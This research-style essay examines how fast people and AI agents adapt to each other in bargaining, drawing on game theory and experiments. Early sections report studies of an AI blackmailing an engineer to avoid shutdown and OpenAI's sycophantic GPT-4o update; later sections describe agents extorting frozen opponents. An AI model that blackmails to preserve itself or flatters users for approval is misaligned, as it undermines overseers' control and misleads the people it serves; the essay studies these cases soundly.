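Public text takes longer to affect how AI agents behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think Claude's safety training at the time did not cover such situations well, so the model fell back on expectations from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.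 Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, though none of the stories targeted these dilemmas. If stories can do this, what people write about how AI agents haggle could affect how later models haggle.

The same research gives an idea of the delay. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, but its pre-training ended before Anthropic published its first study of these dilemmas in mid-2025. The model was still in use in December 2026. An account of how people bargain with AI agents could likewise be missing from the weights of an agent still in use well over a year after the account was published.

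None of these routes measures who got the larger share. If the people who bargain with an agent also rate it, training can even move the agent towards behaviour that gives those people a larger share, whereas in the replicator equations each population adapts to its own payoffs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

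The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Stored memories also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that this was general.

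Users also influenced the launch decision. Those who tried the new version in a small live test seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and went with the users' reactions, a decision it later described as wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality couldn't suit them all. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An agent that learns from each customer's first reaction to a price would make the same mistake, because a discount that pleases a customer today may teach them to hold out for a bigger one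 next month.

The episode also shows why a single number for the AI side's speed can be misleading. OpenAI normally took about ten weeks to give GPT-4o new weights, but it changed the model's instructions overnight and restored its old weights in a day. A developer that has kept the weights can bring back last month's negotiating behaviour exactly, which a human population cannot do. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights even for retired models.

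Users can also become attached to a model that their own approval helped to shape. When OpenAI moved to withdraw GPT-4o, some users campaigned to keep it. The technology news site VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model had catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also lists the loss to users who value a particular model as a downside of retiring it. If such attachment makes developers reluctant to change a model, the habits people formed with one version would constrain the next. The evidence for this feedback loop is still mostly anecdotal and concerns companionship and tone more than money.

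### How far a round of fine-tuning reaches

A developer might train a new version to write better code and find that it also bargains harder. How likely this is depends on how much training in one kind of situation affects behaviour in others.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in their tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

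A very different dataset, in which a *user* faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, matched that result with only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles.

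The model that learned from the advice also behaved better on a broader set of tests, whereas training on test-like dilemmas carried over poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

Bargaining might work similarly, although Kutasov and colleagues did not test it. Training an agent on transcripts of firm price negotiations might make it firm only in similar negotiations, while training it to advise people on negotiation might change its own demands in every negotiation. If so, the amount of training data would not reliably predict how much a new release changes the agent's bargaining.

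In experiments on a smaller model, the improvements survived later reinforcement learning and even grew. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account of Anthropic's experience, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most obvious methods generalised badly and had to search for the ones that worked. A customer may therefore find that a new version is tougher about price but as accommodating about delivery dates as before.

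The training itself can be very quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The best methods substantially reduced the failures, and they also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If half an hour can be enough to change a well-understood behaviour, the two months between releases probably depend more on testing, other improvements and the developer's own plans than on training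 time.

### A calculation for a frozen AI

The two-strategy game can show what happens between releases if people learn and the AI does not. The following calculation uses the equations in Veller and colleagues, who did not examine this case.

Let the AI be population 1, and let x be the share of its play that goes to its preferred strategy, A. People are population 2, and y is the share of them who play D, the selfish strategy. Freezing the AI means setting m to zero, so x never changes and only one equation is left:

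dy/dt = n · y(1 − y) · [(2 − k) − (3 − k)x]

The bracket is now a constant. If x is above (2 − k)/(3 − k), the bracket is negative, so selfishness dies out among people and they settle on C, which favours the AI. If x is below that value, people settle on D and the AI gets the worse deal. The outcome doesn't depend on how selfish people were at the start, as long as some of them played each strategy.

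If every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the AI's chance of getting its preferred convention is the part of the range above the threshold:

1 − (2 − k)/(3 − k) = 1/(3 − k)

| k | Threshold for x | AI's chance of its preferred convention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The figure for k = 1.5 is the upper limit that O'Connor pointed out for the slower side in these equations. Being frozen helps the AI when k is above 1, as in the Red King effect, and hurts it when k is below 1, as in the Red Queen effect.

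People can settle before the AI has fully committed. If x is 0.5 and k is 1.5, people become generous even though the AI is selfish only half the time. The AI would then earn 2 from A and only 1.5 from B, so a developer who responded to payoffs would complete the convention by making the next version more selfish.

For k = 1.5, a frozen AI's odds of getting its preferred convention fall quickly as groups grow in the games of Gokhale and Traulsen. When each member of the fast population deals with two members of the slow one at once, their formula puts the threshold at about 44 per cent generous, so the AI would get its preferred convention from 44 per cent of starting points instead of 67. In groups of twenty, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent, so people concede only if almost all the AI agents are selfish.

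### Encounters per update

The calculation assumes that people have time to settle before the AI changes. Encounters per update gives a rough measure of how much time they get:

encounters per update = encounters per day × days between lasting changes

For somebody who deals with an agent five times a day, this gives:

| Time between lasting changes | Encounters per update |
|---|---|
| 5 hours, as at Cursor | About 1 |
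| 57 days, the 2026 average for Claude Opus | 285 |
| 90 days | 450 |
| 1 year on the same version | 1,825 |

A person who deals with the agent once a month would have only three encounters in 90 days.

How many encounters people need depends on how fast they learn and on how clear the lesson is. With x fixed, the equation for y has an exact solution. If s stands for the bracket, then:

y/(1 − y) = [starting value of y/(1 − y)] × e^(n·s·t)

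Suppose, for illustration, that each encounter counts as 0.05 units of time, n is 1, k is 1.5, and 60 per cent of people are selfish at first. If the AI is selfish 60 per cent of the time, s is −0.4, and the share of selfish people falls by about half a percentage point in the first encounter. That share would reach 5 per cent after about 170 encounters. At five encounters a day, this would take about 34 days, well within a 90-day release cycle.

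If the AI is selfish 40 per cent of the time, it is still above the threshold of one third, but s is only −0.1 and people need about 670 encounters to adapt. That takes 134 days, so a new version may be released before they finish. People learn slowly from an agent near the threshold because the two strategies give them similar payoffs.

People's habits can also outlast a model version. Suppose all but 2 per cent of people have settled on generosity when a softer version arrives that is selfish 20 per cent of the time. It would take about 680 encounters for 95 per cent of people to become selfish. A developer who replaced the softer version after 90 days might never find out that it was losing the AI its advantage.

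The frozen limit is therefore a fair approximation for people who deal with one version hundreds of times, provided that the agent isn't close to the threshold and nobody edits its instructions or notes. It is a poor approximation for a system that updates every five hours, because the agent may have changed by the next encounter. It is also poor for people who meet an agent a few times a year, because they may see a new version before they have learned much about the old one. If the developer trains each version on its bargaining results, these people may adapt more slowly than the agent does.

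The faulty GPT-4o update was live for about four days, or 20 encounters for somebody who used it five times a day. On the figures above, nobody would have settled into new habits by then, but users evidently had time to notice that something had changed.

### The slow side as first mover

A frozen agent resembles the player who moves first in a game where players take turns. *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) models a host species, such as humans, and its symbionts, the organisms that live on or in it, such as gut bacteria. Each host interacts only with its own group of symbionts. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the host, the outcome is the same as if the host had moved first and the symbionts had then responded. This result holds across a wide range of settings, including games with many players or a continuous range of strategies.

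This seems to conflict with the frozen-limit calculation, in which a slow AI is at a disadvantage when k is below 1. The results differ because of who adapts to whom. Suppose k is 0.5 and two companies use AI agents with separate groups of customers. The first company's agent is always selfish, so its customers learn to be generous and it earns 2. The second company's agent is always generous, so its customers learn to be selfish and it earns 1. When the companies compare results, the second has good reason to copy the first. The same reasoning holds for any k between 0 and 2.

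Now suppose that the same customers deal with both agents and can't tell them apart. They meet a selfish agent half the time, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so they become selfish. The selfish agent then earns nothing and the generous one earns 1. This time the first company has reason to copy the second. Adapting slowly therefore benefits an agent when its customers learn about that particular agent, but may not when they learn about AI agents in general.

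Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast in their models. A slow host can have the advantage when it alone deals with many symbionts, as a fig does with its wasps, but the faster side has the advantage when each side deals with many partners, as plants and some soil fungi do. An employee who uses the same company assistant every day is in a position more like the wasp's, while a shopper who compares offers from a dozen sellers' agents is in one more like the fungus's.

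Moving first is an advantage only when both sides gain from fitting their behaviour together. Damore and Gore found that it is a handicap in antagonistic relationships, such as those between hosts and parasites. Veller and colleagues model these cases with a simple game in which population 1 gets 1 if the two sides' choices match and population 2 gets 1 if they don't. If population 1 is frozen and plays one option 70 per cent of the time, a partner who adapts will always play the other option, and population 1 will earn 0.3 on average. Population 1 does best by choosing each option half the time, which earns it 0.5. A frozen fraud detector is in this position, and so is a negotiating agent whose bluffs follow a pattern that people can learn.

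### When developers choose on purpose

A developer can look ahead when deciding how the next version of a model should bargain, just as a company can when it edits an agent's instructions. Neither the replicator equations nor the Moran process describes this foresight.

*Stackelberg games*, in which a leader chooses first and followers respond, come closer. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* applies the idea to a deliberate leader whose followers evolve, such as a doctor treating a tumour. A naive leader ignores how the followers will change, and sometimes takes the strongest action available in the belief that it must be the best. A more enlightened leader accounts for how the followers will respond and evolve.

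The difference can decide who gets the larger share. Suppose again that k = 1.5, with 60 per cent of people selfish. A generous agent earns 1.2 and a selfish one 0.8, so a developer who looks only at current results releases a generous version. People then learn to be selfish, and the generous agent's earnings fall to 1. A developer who anticipates this response releases an always selfish version and accepts lower earnings at first. With the illustrative learning speed used above, the selfish version earns more than 1.2 after about 16 encounters and eventually earns 2. If the developer cares only about the agent's earnings after people have adjusted, a fully selfish version is best for any k between 0 and 2.

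Few developers would reason exactly like this. A company that sells an assistant to the public may want its users to do well, and it may lose them if they do badly.

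## How fast people adapt to AI systems

The calculation for a frozen AI assumed that people learn while the agent stays the same. Some models also make this assumption. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), AI agents play the ultimatum game by a preset rule, and only the humans learn, by copying successful strategies. People can learn from every encounter, but their speed varies widely. One person can adjust to a new system within minutes. A habit takes longer to spread through a population, and a company or a parliament may need years to change a rule.

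### Adjusting to a new model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to reproduce a picture with an image generator. They randomly gave each person either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. The final sample contained 1,893 people.

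DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, and the gap widened with each attempt. Their images were also closer to the target, by about 0.19 standard deviations. To separate the model's contribution from the users', Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The better model alone produced 51 per cent of the improvement, and the rest came from people writing prompts that suited it. Those prompts brought no significant gain on DALL-E 2, which suggests that people had adjusted to DALL-E 3 in particular and weren't just trying harder.

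Ten attempts can be enough for people to adapt, and skilled users did not clearly adapt more than unskilled ones. But each person used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people drop habits formed with an older one. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who tune their prompts closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. This reduced the better model's benefit by 58 per cent, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. Automatic adjustments by an AI system can evidently undo what people have learned.

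### Learning to cooperate with GPT-5.2

Unlike the picture task, the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) gave each person an opponent. In it, 180 people played against GPT-5.2 and 54 played against each other. Each person played seven games totalling 30 rounds. The software reset GPT-5.2 before every game, so only the person could carry anything over from earlier games.

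Among the 54 people who couldn't chat with GPT-5.2, both sides cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and 52 per cent in the last three. The last games were shorter, which left less time for cooperation to break down, but part of the rise probably came from learning.

People still had a good deal left to learn. GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and then mostly copied the person's last move. Against a partner that does exactly this, somebody who always cooperates earns 30 points a round, while somebody who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one. Games lasted five rounds on average, so the expected totals are:

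- always cooperate: 5 × 30 = 150
- always defect: 37 + 4 × 17 = 105

Even so, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of the people without chat followed the second strategy.

These figures allow a rough check on the illustrative learning speed used in the frozen-AI calculation. The odds of joint cooperation doubled between the early and late games, perhaps 15 to 20 rounds apart. In that calculation, with an AI that was selfish 60 per cent of the time, people's odds of being selfish changed by a factor of about 1.4 over the same number of encounters. The two games have different payoffs, so the comparison is loose, but the illustrative speed was not wildly wrong.

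People adapted to GPT-5.2 much faster through conversation than through experience. When they could chat with it for up to three minutes before each game, they cooperated 84 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without chat. The difference was there from the first round. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 stated a simple rule and kept to it.

An agent that announces a fixed price and sticks to it might likewise teach customers in one message what they would otherwise need dozens of encounters to learn. But customers would have more reason to doubt the announcement, since a seller gains from making a price sound final even when it isn't.

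### Bargaining over repeated rounds

There is less evidence on how people's demands change when they bargain repeatedly with language models. In *GLEE* (2024), a set of economic games in ordinary language, people and models took turns making each other offers. The opening offer influenced people more than it influenced models. An agent that opens high may therefore raise people's expectations within a single negotiation, before they learn anything about what it will accept.

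*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests how well models predict human choices. Its data include 1,788 human bargaining decisions from these games and the decisions of 195 people who played ten rounds of other games against choices computed in advance from GPT-4. These records might also show whether people's demands change over time.

Small experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people or models adapt faster. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared them in a repeated trust game, where one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. People rewarded generous partners and punished selfish ones, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard, both now outdated, did not adapt in this way. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), people took longer than the best model to adjust after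 an opponent changed strategy, but only ten people took part.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, followed 1,395 people over 30 rounds of an auction. Two bidders competed for 100 points. Both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the points. Some people faced another person, and others faced a neural network that was trained on human bidding and did not learn during play.

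In the first round, the median closing price was about 75 against an agent and about 47 between two people. By the third or fourth round, prices against agents had fallen below those between people and stayed there. Since the agents weren't learning, people's learning probably explains much of this fall, although the agents also reacted to the bids they faced.

Some pairs of people settled into a truce, taking turns to win at low prices. Both players finished with a profit in 14.9 per cent of human pairs, but in only 5.1 per cent of pairs with an agent. Ferraz and Houf think the agents had seen too few truces in training to learn to take part in one. People can't establish a convention that the other side is unable to follow, however fast they learn.

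An agent that keeps learning can also affect how much people give way. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), 66 people negotiated with two versions of an agent that estimated their emotions. The version that kept learning about each person won about 9 percentage points more in concessions. Its final result was only slightly better, at 0.75 compared with 0.73 on the scale used, and people's own results did not differ significantly. The version that kept learning therefore had a small advantage, but in a richer negotiation than the Nash demand game.

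None of these experiments tracked people's demands against a current language model over a long series of Nash demand games, so any figure for how fast people concede to such a model is a guess.

### Expectations that people bring with them

People also start with beliefs about AI, and experience doesn't necessarily change how they act on them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three. Each group divided 12 points a round for ten rounds, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and nobody could see their own label.

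When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they offered the "human" an average of 3.3 points in their first proposal and the "AI" 2.4. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less than the others. Telling people that the AI represented a human made no clear difference.

Neither the gap in offers nor the gap in earnings changed noticeably over the ten rounds, even though the supposed AI players bargained exactly as people do. Players had little reason to change, so this need not mean they learned slowly. In two-player deals, those who had faced one opponent of each kind kept about 5.4 points with an AI partner and 5.3 with a human one, a difference that could easily be chance. Behaviour that doesn't affect payoffs doesn't change in the replicator equations either.

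Such distrust could still help people if the AI agent also adapts, because high opening demands give it more reason to concede. If the agent does not adapt, those demands affect only how long people take to settle.

Fairness norms can also slow people's adaptation. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) describes how people in bargaining experiments often take less advantage of a strong position than theory predicts. Someone who prefers an equal split will respond less to a chance of getting more. In the models, this weaker response is weak selection, which lowers the adaptation rate however often the person bargains.

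### How quickly groups of people agree

Individual learning produces a convention only once enough people have learned the same thing. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, measured how long this takes when people have no conflict of interest. In their naming game, paired players chose a name for a face in a picture, earning 50 cents if they chose the same name and losing 25 cents if they didn't. Players changed partners after each round and didn't know how many people were in the group.

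In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name passed 60 per cent by round 12, and everyone was using it by rounds 20 to 22. A group of 96 took about as long. The result was the same when people chose from ten names listed in random order instead of inventing their own.

This is fairly comparable to Bin Tareaf's test of language models with shuffled name lists. Five of the fastest models needed about 6 to 11 encounters per agent, while the people needed about 20 for complete agreement. The two experiments may not have used the same standard of agreement, and the models already preferred the same name. Still, people don't appear to be faster than the models in this kind of game.

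The structure of the group affected people more than its size. When each person could meet only four others, pairs succeeded no more than 75 per cent of the time after 25 rounds, and on average only a third of the group used the most popular name. Local groups had settled on different names and stuck to them. Similarly, customers who hear about an AI agent only from a few colleagues could develop different habits in different offices, even if they all deal with the same model.

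### What the minority experiment shows about speed

In bargaining, people took longer and never agreed completely. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin) reports the closest human test of the Red King effect. Each trial had 100 rounds. The two minority members bargained in every round, while the six majority members took turns and played about 33 rounds each, so each minority member got about three times as much experience.

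In the first 20 rounds, minority and majority members demanded the smaller share about equally often. In the last 20, minority members did so 69 per cent of the time and majority members 50 per cent. The gap was in the predicted direction in nine of the 14 trials. Because there were so few trials, *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* treats the result as only suggestive.

The gap grew during play, which fits an explanation based on learning speed, because a difference in temperament between the groups should have shown up from the start. Participants also didn't know that there were two groups, so prejudice can't explain the gap. But the experimenters varied neither group size nor learning speed from trial to trial, and group size affects more than the amount of practice. For example, majority members spent two thirds of the session waiting. A cleaner test would use groups of equal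 size and let one side change its demand only every tenth round. This would also be closer to bargaining with an AI agent between releases.

Individual habits were strong. Some participants chose one demand at the start and never tried the other, even when this cost them money. In several trials, some majority members did not take advantage even after most of the minority had given way. The models predict that everyone in a group eventually behaves alike, but these groups were still far from that after 100 rounds.

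### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

Outside the laboratory, the best measurements of how a population adapts to AI concern vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" far more than people did. "Delve" soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but chatbots may have written some of that text, so the increase doesn't show that scientists changed their own word choices.

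Researchers have therefore turned to unscripted speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compares about 11 million words of podcast conversation from before 2022 with as many from after. Such a comparison can't easily rule out that any words used more often after 2022 were becoming more popular anyway.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, dealt with this problem more thoroughly. Their data now cover 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They then measured how far the favoured word departed from this combination afterwards. For "delve", the results were:

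| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all types | +9% | −35% |

Only some of these figures are statistically clear, including the rise in science and technology and the final fall in the general sample. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the rise was statistically clear for 13 of them. The typical peak was about 50 per cent above the expected level.

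When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, the effect disappeared, so a longer-running trend is an unlikely explanation. Some uncertainty remains because ChatGPT could have affected the comparison words too, and podcast speakers aren't typical of the public. The data also don't show whether a speaker picked up a word from a chatbot, an article or a friend. This hardly matters for measuring how fast a whole population adapts, since imitating other people is one way populations adapt.

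In an experiment with 496 people, direct contact with a chatbot was enough to change their choice of words. They played a short picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

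One person can therefore pick up a word in minutes, but the effect on podcasts peaked around mid-2024, roughly a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and then reversed. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it had a reputation as an AI word. OpenAI's models also changed, and GPT-5 uses the word much less than its predecessors. Because both people and models were changing, it is harder to say which caused the fall.

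People may adopt bargaining habits at a different speed than they adopt words. Speakers weren't paid more for saying "delve", so the podcasts show how fast a habit can spread, but not how strongly people respond to payoffs. Bargaining habits might spread faster because money is at stake, or more slowly because people hear each other talk all day but seldom see each other's deals.

An AI agent's habits could spread more easily because most people talk to the same few AI systems. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a well-connected source that never changed its preferred word had much more influence than an ordinary speaker that also never changed its word, and it influenced speakers who had no direct contact with it. A frozen agent that bargains with a large share of a market would be in a similar position.

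### Companies and laws

Many people who deal with an AI agent at work can't freely choose what to demand. A buyer may learn within a week that a supplier's agent always gives a further 5 per cent discount when pressed, but company policy may still forbid haggling over small orders. If the company reviews that policy once a year, its lasting behaviour changes only once a year, however quickly the buyer learns. At the 2026 pace of a new Claude Opus every 57 days, the supplier could switch to a new version six times between reviews, which would make the human side slower to change than the AI side.

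Jahani and colleagues compare this with earlier technologies such as the personal computer, which brought only modest benefits until people and organisations developed the skills and practices to use them well. They point out that people have much less time to do this with AI because models change so often. A company's tested prompts can stop working well with the next version, and so could its instructions to staff on how to negotiate with a particular agent.

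Laws usually change even more slowly, but a new one can affect everybody at once, as a release changes every copy of a model. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Ferraz and Houf note that it doesn't settle what else people should be told, and their auction experiment suggests that the wording matters. Telling people that they might face a machine trained to play optimally lowered the median price by 8.8 points when the actual opponent was held constant, while mentioning "an AI" had no detectable effect.

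This seems to conflict with the lower offers that Godazgar and colleagues found for players with a plain AI label. But their players could often choose between a "human" and an "AI" in the same group, and the gap in offers was larger when they could. In the auction, each person had only one opponent. A disclosure rule may therefore matter most in markets where people can choose between a human and an AI agent.

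### People who rarely meet an AI agent

Almost all the evidence that people learn quickly comes from participants who had many encounters in a short time, such as ten attempts at a picture in about 20 minutes or 30 rounds of an auction in one session. Someone who meets an AI agent only once a year, when renewing an insurance policy, may have forgotten the details by the next encounter.

People like this resemble the slow-learning majority in O'Connor's simulations. Centola and Baronchelli's groups needed about 20 rounds to agree on a name, which would take more than a year and a half at one encounter a month. Such people will mostly rely on what they have heard from others, or on how they bargain with humans.

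## Agents that adapt quickly by a rule that does not change

Someone who haggles with the same agent every week learns its usual price, how many refusals it takes to bring that price down, how far it falls, and whether other buyers get a reduction too. The agent may retain nothing from these encounters, even though it changes its offer in every one.

### Two readings of the same agent

Suppose an agent divides ten units with each customer. It opens by demanding 6 and drops to 4 if the customer refuses twice. It starts the next conversation at 6 again because its weights are fixed and its context is empty.

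On one reading, this agent is a fast learner. After two bad results, it changes its behaviour within a minute and arrives at the best reply to a stubborn customer, who may need weeks to change a habit. If this counts as learning, the AI adapts faster than people do, and the Red King effect favours people in a game with k above 1.

On the other reading, the agent has learned nothing. A response rule is a fixed mapping from the history of an interaction to the next move. "6, 6, then 4" is such a rule, and so is P(d | h, W) as long as W stays the same. The rule already included the drop to 4 before the conversation began. Customers can learn across conversations how to play against the rule, which stays the same until somebody changes the agent. The AI is then the slower side to adapt, so the Red King effect favours it.

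Conventions between populations form over many conversations, which supports the second reading. But an agent that gives way to anyone who refuses twice is unlikely to keep the larger share that this reading seems to predict for it. Work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma helps to explain why.

### Extortion strategies

In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that one player of the repeated game can force an unequal division of the gains. The player needs only four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In one of their examples, these are:

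| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, the long-run average scores then satisfy:

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player 1, and the extortioner gains three times as much above that from any cooperation as the partner does. A partner who always defects earns 1. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds, so the partner averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, although this helps the extortioner much more.

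An extortioner reacts to its partner in every round, so within the game it is as quick as any learner. Its advantage comes from keeping its four probabilities fixed. Press and Dyson write that against a partner who only moves towards higher payoffs, the extortioner can leave the strategy running unattended. Resistance makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response, in which case the game becomes an ultimatum game. They also prove that the equation still holds if the partner remembers more of the past or switches strategies rapidly.

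Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, asked whether evolution would produce extortionate strategies. In a single large population it doesn't, because extortioners meet each other and get only the payoff for mutual defection. The result is different when two separate populations play each other and evolve at different speeds.

The simulation had 40 hosts, each with its own group of 20 symbionts, as in Damore and Gore's model. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3. When both species evolved at the same speed, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they gained at first by cooperating less. The hosts then evolved extortion strategies, which made cooperation worthwhile for the symbionts again, and the hosts' average gain was more than ten times the symbionts'. These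 figures come from single runs that the paper describes as typical.

Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion lasts only if the extorting population adapts much more slowly than its partners. An extortioner whose partners all cooperate could earn more by defecting every time. If the extorting population adapts quickly, it switches to defection, its partners stop cooperating, and both sides lose.

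The hosts combine fast and slow adaptation much as a frozen agent does. Their strategies react in every round, but the population's strategies rarely change. However, evolution had selected the hosts' rule for its payoff after the symbionts had adjusted to it. A language model's way of responding to refusals may come from training that did not account for how people would adjust.

### A frozen learner against one that can still train

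*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with neural networks that were tiny compared with language models. The networks played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each network could use the whole history of the current game, much as a language model uses its context.

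In the main experiment, each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs, which cooperated with fixed probabilities that depended on the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random, so the programs varied widely. Each agent had to work out from the moves alone which kind of opponent it faced.

Agents with this training learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up in mutual defection if the researchers identified the opponent at the start or took the simple programs out of the training. Cooperation therefore seems to have depended on the agents' need to work out whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues then broke the process into steps:

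1. They trained an agent against the simple programs alone. It learned to recognise how an opponent played and to find the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each game, each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative, and the weight updates then strengthened this tendency.

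The second step is the most relevant to a deployed AI agent. The frozen agent adapted within a game, while its opponent's weights changed only between games, and the frozen agent lost. If adapting within a game counts as learning, it was the fast side and lost as the Red King effect would suggest. If only lasting change counts, it was the slow side, and the effect would not suggest its loss. Its weights contained a rule to give the best reply to whatever the opponent did, so the opponent could choose the behavior that the agent had to reply to.

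Weis and colleagues used two training methods, and the frozen agent's loss depended on the method. The exploiting agent earned about 0.9 per round with one method and about 1.25 with the other, which is more than mutual cooperation pays. Given the payoffs, the frozen agent can't have averaged more than 0.5 in the second case. The more successful exploiter behaved irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suggest that it had found a complex adversarial strategy, not plain extortion.

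A customer dealing with a frozen sales agent is in the exploiter's position, but with far less practice. One of the methods collected 20,000 new games per training phase, while a customer who uses an agent five times a day might encounter one version only a few hundred times. A customer is therefore unlikely to find an obscure weakness alone. But customers can tell each other about weaknesses, and a simple one such as "refuse twice" doesn't take thousands of attempts to find.

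The third step is more like a market in which both sides react during encounters and learn between encounters. With one of the training methods in this step, some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found that a slower learner can also steer a faster one when both are language models. They used two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One copy updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", updated only after five games and was trained on its total reward over those five.

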